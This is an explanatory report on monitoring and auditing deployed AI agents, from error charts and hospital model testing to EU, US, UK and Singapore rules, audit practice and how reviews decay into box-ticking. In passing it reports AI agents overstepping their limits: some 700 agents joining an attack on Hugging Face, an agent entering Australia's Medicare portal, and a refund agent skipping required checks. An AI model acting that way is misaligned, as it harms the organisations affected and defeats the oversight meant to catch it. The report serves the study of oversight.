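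A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, uses each week's result as it arrives. The deployer picks a number between the 8 errors it expects at 2% and the 12 it would expect at 3%, for example 10. Each week it adds the errors above 10 to a running score, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the score fall below zero. When the score reaches 10, it investigates. Here is a possible run after the rate has risen:

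| Week | Errors in 400 cases | Change | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | +1 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | +4 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | +2 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 12: alarm |

No single week came near 17 errors, but the small excesses added up. On average, this chart detects the rise in about five and a half weeks.

| Method | Alarm at | False alarm about once in | Average wait after a rise to 3% |
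|---|---|---|---|
| Single weeks | 17 errors in 400 | 6 years | 10 weeks |
| Four weeks pooled, usual limit | 49 errors in 1,600 | 28 years | 9 weeks |
| Four weeks pooled, lower limit | 46 errors in 1,600 | 7 years | 6 to 7 weeks |
| CUSUM | Running score of 10 | 7 years | 5 to 6 weeks |

The single-week chart is still worth keeping for sudden failures. If the error rate jumped to 6%, the chart would flag the change in the first week about 95% of the time, compared with about 83% for the CUSUM.

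None of this works well for the refund shop, which reviews only 35 random cases a week. Its single-week alarm would need four errors to go off, and an error rate of 3% would produce four or more about one week in fifty. The shop would do better to chart something it can count in all 2,000 cases, such as requests that the payment tool refused. The line on any of these charts also falls when reviewers miss more errors.

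### What hospitals do

The best measurements of how organisations test AI after buying it come from US hospitals. They cover predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month. These models don't plan or act, so the figures are only a rough guide to how organisations test agents.

One of these models, sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, shows why a hospital should test for itself. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83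 in its own documents. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Their data ended in October 2019. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was producing spurious alerts, even though nobody had altered it.

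Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In a small randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, also published in 2022, patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. A model can evidently be useful in one hospital and perform poorly in another, and a supplier's average performance figures won't show that difference.

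Performance can also vary from month to month. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored about 0.70 on the same scale over 19 weeks of use, though its score varied between 0.66 and 0.74.

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to measure how many hospitals test their predictive models locally. About 65% of hospitals used such models, according to Nong's school, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to MedTech Dive. Local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger group (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy,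 bias*).

The newest federal figures come from the 2024 edition of the same survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these shares of hospitals that use predictive AI:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy, any models | 80% | 82% |
| Tested accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
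| Tested for bias, any models | 73% | 74% |
| Tested for bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch, any models | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures seem to match the stricter measure for 2023, which counts hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so the comparable rise is to about 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Comparing her 61% with the 82% would overstate the improvement. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives nearly the same rates on the stricter measure. Hospitals that already tested some models have begun to test more of them, while the share that test any has hardly changed.

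Even these figures may overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and they described their own practice. A further 18% of those using predictive AI answered "don't know" to the question about monitoring after launch, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. Hospitals could have answered yes whether they checked each model once after installation or plotted its errors every week. The figures also don't show how many hospitals changed or withdrew a model because of what they found.

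### Rules that require repeated review

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies with the Act. The provider must have a written plan for this that is proportionate to the risk. Much of the data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The Act sets no interval for retesting and no general limit on errors. Like the duty to report incidents, Article 72 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

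In the United States, M-25-21 already applies to federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on things such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that includes a schedule for reassessment and the requirements that apply after a significant modification. Someone in the agency who didn't help to develop the system reviews the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must conduct tests and periodic human review "where feasible", to detect changes in the system, its data or its context. The minimum practices also include training, human oversight, appeals and feedback from users.

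Vought gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This is much stricter than Article 72, but the memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an agency meets the requirement by having a review process. It also lets agencies decide how often to review, whereas the 2024 memorandum it replaced required human review at least once a year.

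An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that complying would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

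### What US agencies reported in 2026

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, of which 445 were high-impact. Over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Agencies compiled these inventories before the April deadline, so the figure shows how much work remained but not how many agencies missed the deadline.

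After the deadline, a trade publication asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the answers varied widely:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
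- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished and the independent review as not completed.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one high-impact use in operation that did not yet meet all the requirements.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had published no update and did not respond.

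Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

Agencies more often took a system out of the high-impact category, which removes the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Brookings found 32 earlier downgrades between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the system's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

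That reason can be sound, because a tool that only finds documents needs less testing than one that ranks suspects. But agencies draw the line in different places. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that Health and Human Services classed two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, while Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its uses that way. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office has since advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category.

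Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the tool's risk management entries. It also reclassified a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries. The department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and retired two high-impact immigration uses: a score that predicted whether people would abscond and a tool for screening job applications. FedScoop doesn't report whether poor test results led to either retirement.

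A revised Homeland Security directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that this power alarms experts. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that the officer must document the reasons for a waiver and can't override law or governmentwide policy. The department must therefore still follow the conditions for waivers in M-25-21, but the officer can lift prohibitions that exist only in the department's own rules.

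## Audits, boards and regulators as a check on the reviewers

Once a month, Moreau rereads five of the cases that the refund shop's reviewers have ticked. In late November, nobody had opened 44 of the 50 ticked traces, and checking five random cases against the access log would almost certainly have revealed this. She is less likely to notice occasional skipping. If the reviewers skip five traces in fifty, a random sample of five will include none of the skipped ones 58% of the time.

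Moreau is also deputy to Brandt, who owns the agent. She answers for the agent when Brandt is on holiday, so a bad finding may reflect on her. Her position also makes it hard to tell the managing director that Brandt gives the reviewers too little time. Banks have a standard way of dealing with such conflicts.

### The three lines in a bank

Suppose a bank's card department uses an agent to settle disputed payments. The department, as the first line, runs the agent, reads its traces and corrects its faults. The second line, a risk or compliance function, sets standards and challenges the department. It might ask why the reviewers only sample disputes under €500, or oppose giving the agent a new task before anyone has tested it. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors. Internal auditors don't write the agent's instructions or approve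 its launch, because they would then have to audit their own decisions.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, looked at how selected banks managed AI in mid-2024. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), its paper on the findings, describes forums where risk, legal, technology, audit and business staff coordinate the oversight of AI. Most of the banks kept an inventory of where they used AI and for which approved purposes. The unit responsible for model risk often made the final decision on whether a tool counted as AI, so a department couldn't avoid the controls by calling its tool something else.

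Some banks were stricter about independence than others. They used "validation" and "review" for checks by either an independent party or another developer, depending on the risk. MAS was collecting good practices to share, so its paper doesn't show how many banks fell short of them.

A shop with eight hours a week for review can't set up two more departments. But its finance manager, who has no part in running the agent, could spend an hour each quarter questioning the sample and the limits. Once a year, an outside accountant could test the reviews and report to the directors without Brandt present.

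### Internal audit for AI developers

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defense model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues that the companies building the most capable AI models need the third line, internal audit.

He argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that a developer can do little to prevent harm once a model is in use. Developers also don't seem to follow best practice in managing risk. A board that relies on what managers tell it may therefore believe that safeguards work when they don't. Internal auditors could look for ineffective safeguards, report directly to the board and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

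For example, a developer may promise to delay any model that exceeds a limit in a safety test. An auditor could examine one past release to find out things that another safety test would not show, such as whether staff tested the version that customers received, who saw the result, and whether any of those people had the power to stop the release.

External checks don't yet fill this gap. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), they are still largely limited to narrow technical areas and mostly don't cover models that developers use internally before release. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was unreleased.

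Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction. Engineers have to answer questions and find records, which is a real drawback for a company racing its competitors. But if auditors examine two past releases a year in depth, the other releases can go ahead without them.

The more serious objection is that senior managers can capture internal auditors, influencing what they examine and how bluntly they report, especially if those managers also set the auditors' budget and pay. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors really control who is appointed or dismissed as chief auditor, and read what she sends them.

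Schuett's third limitation is that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The American bank Wells Fargo had internal auditors when its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank's independent directors reported in April 2017 that internal audit had generally judged the controls for detecting such misconduct effective, but hadn't tried to find out why so many employees were cheating. An auditor of the refund shop could make the same mistake by confirming that all fifty ticks were there every week.

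Schuett argues for internal audit at AI developers by analogy with other industries. The analogy gives good reasons to try it, but Schuett does not measure how many failures it would prevent.

### "A human reviews every refund"

Auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed, one that is in place and one that has worked over a period. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, applies this distinction to promises of human review. Suppose the refund shop's policy contains the sentence "A human reviews every refund."

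The auditor first checks whether the control would catch the fault if everyone followed the policy. Reviewing 2,000 refunds a week at five minutes each would take 167 hours. The two reviewers have six hours between them on a Tuesday, or about eleven seconds per refund. That is enough time to compare the amount with the order price, but not to discover that the agent never queried the warehouse, so the auditor can reject the control on its design before looking at any records.

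The shop does require an employee to approve refunds above €200. To check whether this narrower control is in place, the auditor requests a test refund of €250 and watches whether the payment waits for approval. The test takes a few minutes but shows only how the system behaves that day.

It is harder to establish whether the control has worked all year. The auditor draws 25 approved refunds from the whole year, including the weeks before Christmas, checks whether the employee opened the trace, and makes each decision again. If she finds nothing wrong, the true share of faulty approvals could still be as high as about 12%, by the rule of three. She should report that figure, or at least the sample size, in her conclusion.

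The Mondaq article lists eight elements for testing whether a control can operate. For the approval of large refunds, the auditor might ask:

| Element | Question at the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Does approval also apply if the agent splits €300 into two payments of €150? |
| Actor | Who approves refunds at weekends? |
| Information | Does the approval screen show the warehouse entry, or only the customer and the amount? |
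| Authority | Can the employee refuse without missing her target for cases closed per hour? |
| Timing | Does the money wait until she has decided? |
| Evidence | Does the log show what she opened, or only that she clicked "approve"? |
| Response | What happens to a refund she rejects? |
| Feedback | Does her reason reach the Tuesday group? |

The shop should also replace the sentence in its policy with one an auditor could disprove: "Before we pay more than €200, an employee opens the trace and the warehouse entry and records her decision. Every Tuesday, two reviewers read 50 cases, including 35 drawn at random." This is less reassuring than "every refund", but the shop can do it with the staff it has.

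The same distinction appears in SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant assesses a software supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. If the supplier of the refund agent offers only a Type 1 report, the shop can't tell from it whether the supplier followed its own procedures last winter.

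### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. It applies to developers and deployers, and contains a cycle of checks that resembles the three lines. The organisation

1. decides what to monitor and evaluates the results
2. carries out internal audits at planned intervals, using auditors who are objective and impartial
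3. has top management review the whole arrangement at planned intervals, including audit results, monitoring results and earlier corrective actions
4. corrects whatever doesn't conform to the standard or to its own rules, looks for the cause and checks whether the correction worked.

At the shop, an internal auditor might find in March that the reviewers had recorded 80 cases as unread since December. The managing director would see this figure at the April management review and have to decide whether to pay for more hours or accept a smaller sample. At the next audit, an auditor would check whether the shop had acted on the decision.

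An organisation can adopt the standard without a certificate. If it wants one, an outside certification body first examines its documents and readiness, then visits to see whether staff work as the documents describe. The certifier normally returns for a smaller audit every year and a full one every three years.

The certificate applies to a management system within a stated scope. It doesn't show how often the refund agent pays the wrong customer, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The scope may also leave out the agent. If the certificate belongs to the agent's supplier, it doesn't cover the instructions Brandt wrote or the hours her reviewers work. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope, the date of the last audit and the list of controls the organisation excluded.

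### What the FCA found in UK firms

On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA's paper has 20 short case studies and draws on supervisory work, industry surveys and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can try out systems. The paper creates no new requirements.

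National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms began using AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI. Some relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, and one had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model.

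The FCA also warned firms against relying too much on human review. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says that manual checks can become a box-ticking exercise and create false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm whose employees repeatedly have to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it. The refund shop did this when it blocked payments that had no warehouse entry instead of asking reviewers to check more carefully.

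The FCA's recommendations for checking the reviewers are fairly conventional. Risk, compliance and internal audit staff need enough expertise to challenge the use of AI and enough authority to intervene. Boards set the limits on risk and should receive regular information about outcomes. The share of reviews completed is a poor measure of outcomes, since the shop's figure would have been 100% in November too. Its directors would learn more from the estimated error rate with its margin of error, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, the number of unread cases and a list of overdue corrective actions.

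The FCA says its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This goes further than Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't cover near misses.

Law firms' summaries of the paper don't give the number of firms behind each failing, so "some firms" could mean a few or many. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. A week later, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Legal 500 points out that these figures describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

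Firms may not keep their agents in this supporting role. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects people to move from approving an agent's actions to observing the results while the agent works within agreed limits. Existing UK rules would still hold named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm, but Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend on outside suppliers. None of the firms he heard from wanted to change these rules, though many were working out how to comply as they automate more.

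### Singapore and the United States

MAS turned its observations into formal expectations on 7 October 2026. Its guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, but the strictness of controls depends on the risk. Boards and senior managers have to oversee the risks, with clear accountability, and institutions remain responsible for AI that they buy from others. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that an institution can use its existing committees if they provide adequate oversight.

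The guidelines take effect in two phases. From October 2027, institutions must have governance, an inventory of AI uses and the ability to assess risks in place. Testing, monitoring and human control follow in October 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The inventory must name the people accountable for each system. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance, so it will be some time before anyone knows whether the guidelines have improved reviews.

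Many descriptions of model oversight in the United States still refer to guidance from 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, well informed and influential enough to bring about changes. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* that it, the Federal Reserve and a third banking agency had replaced that guidance.

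The new version replaces the 2011 guidance, which a bank can no longer cite as the current US standard. It still covers validation, monitoring and governance, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't apply to a refund agent. It is not enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

Examiners have continued to ask about AI. In June, one unnamed source told Reuters that AI came up in every bank examination, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, regulators were asking whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to unnamed sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

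On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes 16 components under six headings, the last of which is assurance. Examiners may check whether a bank tests its controls and keeps enough records to reconstruct an agent's important actions. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

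| Document | Covers AI agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FCA examples, October 2026 | Yes | Illustrates existing rules, adds none |
| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Yes, with more guidance possible | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Not enforceable |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Yes | For examiners; no new requirements for banks |

None of these documents requires an independent audit of every agent. New York City has tried requiring audits for one kind of AI system.

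### New York's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

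In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these audits. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit. Audits appeared for 18 of them, or under 5%. If 30% of the employers used a tool covered by the law, 117 audits were due and 15% appeared. If only 5% did, about 20 were due and 90% appeared. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

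The employer itself judges whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the tool's score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides other conclusions, including those of people. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than a CV, and skip the audit. Similarly, in the banks that MAS reviewed, a control function often decided what counted as AI. Some US agencies have also moved systems out of the category covered by M-25-21's strict rules.

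Incentives may also explain why so few audits appeared. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected candidates evidence they could use in court. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though it can build up daily. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may be part of the reason, so the published results are weak evidence about the tools in general.

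Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed people involved in these audits, who said that definitions were unclear and data was hard for auditors to get. The employer holds some of the data and the tool's supplier holds the rest, much as the refund shop and its supplier may each hold part of a trace.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City enforced the law. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline didn't reach the right place. Even a working hotline might have received few complaints, because rejected candidates seldom know that a tool scored their applications.

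The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They were only potential cases because a website doesn't show how an employer uses a tool. Still, the large difference suggests that the department's review was weak. Without the auditors' review, the department's single finding would have looked like evidence that employers were complying.

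New York's experience shows that an audit requirement needs someone other than the employer to decide who is covered, and an enforcer that looks for violations without waiting for complaints. A public register of hiring tools would help with both. Few employers published a bias audit, so the experience doesn't show that the audits themselves are useless.

### Promises by frontier developers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who would examine a developer's work from inside the company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

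Embedded evaluators could see problems months before an annual auditor would, and might examine models before release. They would also be easier for the company to capture, because they would work beside the people they assess and depend on the company for access. Their independence would depend largely on who chooses and pays them, whether they can pick what to examine, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

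On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). This is close to the structure Schuett proposed, with an outside auditor added. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

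To an auditor, a signature or an appointment shows only that a control exists on paper. A dated report by an auditor or evaluator would show that the control operates, if the report states what she asked to see, what she received and what the company changed as a result.

The clearest example of completed outside work predates the pledges. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It examined how about 1,200 agents had communicated and why about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation shows that a developer can give outsiders enough material for a detailed account. But METR was investigating one known incident, whereas an embedded evaluator would also have to find unreported ones.

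Unlike the accord, a state can attach penalties to such duties. An Illinois bill, SB 315, addresses frontier developers. There are far fewer of them than there are employers in New York, so a regulator could list the companies covered by an audit duty and ask each for its report. The regulator would still need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and the power to obtain the records behind each audit.

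## How required reviews become a formality, and how to tell

By December, the refund shop's weekly review had become little more than ticking boxes, although nobody had decided to give it up. Sociologists and safety researchers have described three ways this happens, and each needs a different remedy.

### Appearance, habit and pressure

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them to. Having the procedure earns approval whether or not it improves the work. If it gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper while staff carry on as before, and managers avoid looking closely at the difference.

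Suppose an online marketplace that lists the shop's goods asks every year whether people regularly review the shop's AI systems. The managing director sets up the Tuesday review so that the shop can answer yes. A finding about the warehouse log is then a nuisance, because it costs money to fix and the marketplace will never ask about it. The reviewers notice that nobody reads their notes and start writing shorter ones.

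Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger describes a different process. Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, and engineers and managers had examined the damage each time. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, these reviewers came to accept the damage as a normal risk, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. NASA still held its reviews before launches, but the people in them gradually accepted more damage.

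At the shop, the reviewers might notice that the agent sometimes pays before a parcel arrives. They follow up ten of these payments, find that all ten parcels turned up, and probably conclude that the shortcut is harmless. But even if 3% of customers never send the goods, all ten parcels will turn up 74% of the time (0.97 to the power of 10). The reviewers record the shortcut as "minor" for a few weeks and then stop recording it. An auditor who checked only the access log would miss this, because the reviewers still opened every trace.

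The third process is pressure to deliver. In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how people who have to save money and effort keep finding small ways to do so, each of which can bring the work a little closer to an accident. Before Christmas, the shop's director sees a daily count of customers waiting for refunds, but no count of unread traces. Moving an hour from the review to refunds shortens the queue that day, but the resulting losses may not show up until the February stocktake.

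All three probably played a part in the November shortcut. A full inbox started it, several weeks without visible harm made it normal, and nobody above the reviewers looked at more than the ticks. Reserving more hours for review helps against pressure. If the director has no use for the findings, more hours won't help, and the findings should also go to someone who answers for the losses, such as the finance manager. A newcomer can check whether standards have slipped by comparing some of last year's cases with the written policy before hearing what the team considers minor.

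### Two studies of a surgical checklist

One well-documented attempt to make a safety routine compulsory comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics, and count the sponges.

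*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared surgical patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half, and hospitals and governments around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before the checklist's introduction at each of 101 hospitals with three months afterwards, excluding the three months immediately on either side of the introduction.

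| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 in eight countries | 101 in Ontario |
| Before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 patients | 109,341 / 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |
| Source of the data | Trained collectors at each hospital | Administrative records |

The differences in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications afterwards, and three had significantly more.

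The checklist may still have saved lives, even though the study found no significant change in deaths. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist, objects that the study was too small to detect such a drop reliably. He is right that it could have missed a modest benefit, but it was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths, and it found no drop close to that size.

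### Why Ontario's results were so different

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without really using the checklist. Its hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody independently observed how well they used it. Gawande compares this to running a drug trial without knowing whether the patients took the drug. He cites British research in which nearly all hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) also found a gap between what hospitals reported and what observers saw in 854 operations.

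The eight hospitals in the first study had much more help than Ontario's. Each needed a local project leader and the support of its management. The researchers told the hospitals where their practice fell short, helped to train the staff and visited every site, whereas Ontario didn't require formal team training. Lucian Leape, a veteran patient safety researcher, told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that doing this properly takes a great deal of support and training.

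This explanation is plausible, but its defenders sometimes overstate it. Gawande writes that Ontario's programme involved no team training or local adaptation, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme, and nine used their own version of the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and so may have been keener, did no better than late ones. Use was also incomplete in the successful study, where teams at the eight hospitals carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before.

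Another explanation is that the first study's estimate of the benefit was too high. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. At one hospital, teams carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have helped, but extra attention or chance could also explain the drop.

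Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to their critics nine months later in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, complaining that almost everyone blamed Ontario's hospitals and few considered that the checklist might not work. Earlier research had suggested that far fewer than half of surgical deaths were avoidable even with perfect care. But their study was also a before-and-after comparison, so it shares some of the weaknesses they point out. Its advantage is that it covered nearly every hospital in the province, including those that would never have volunteered.

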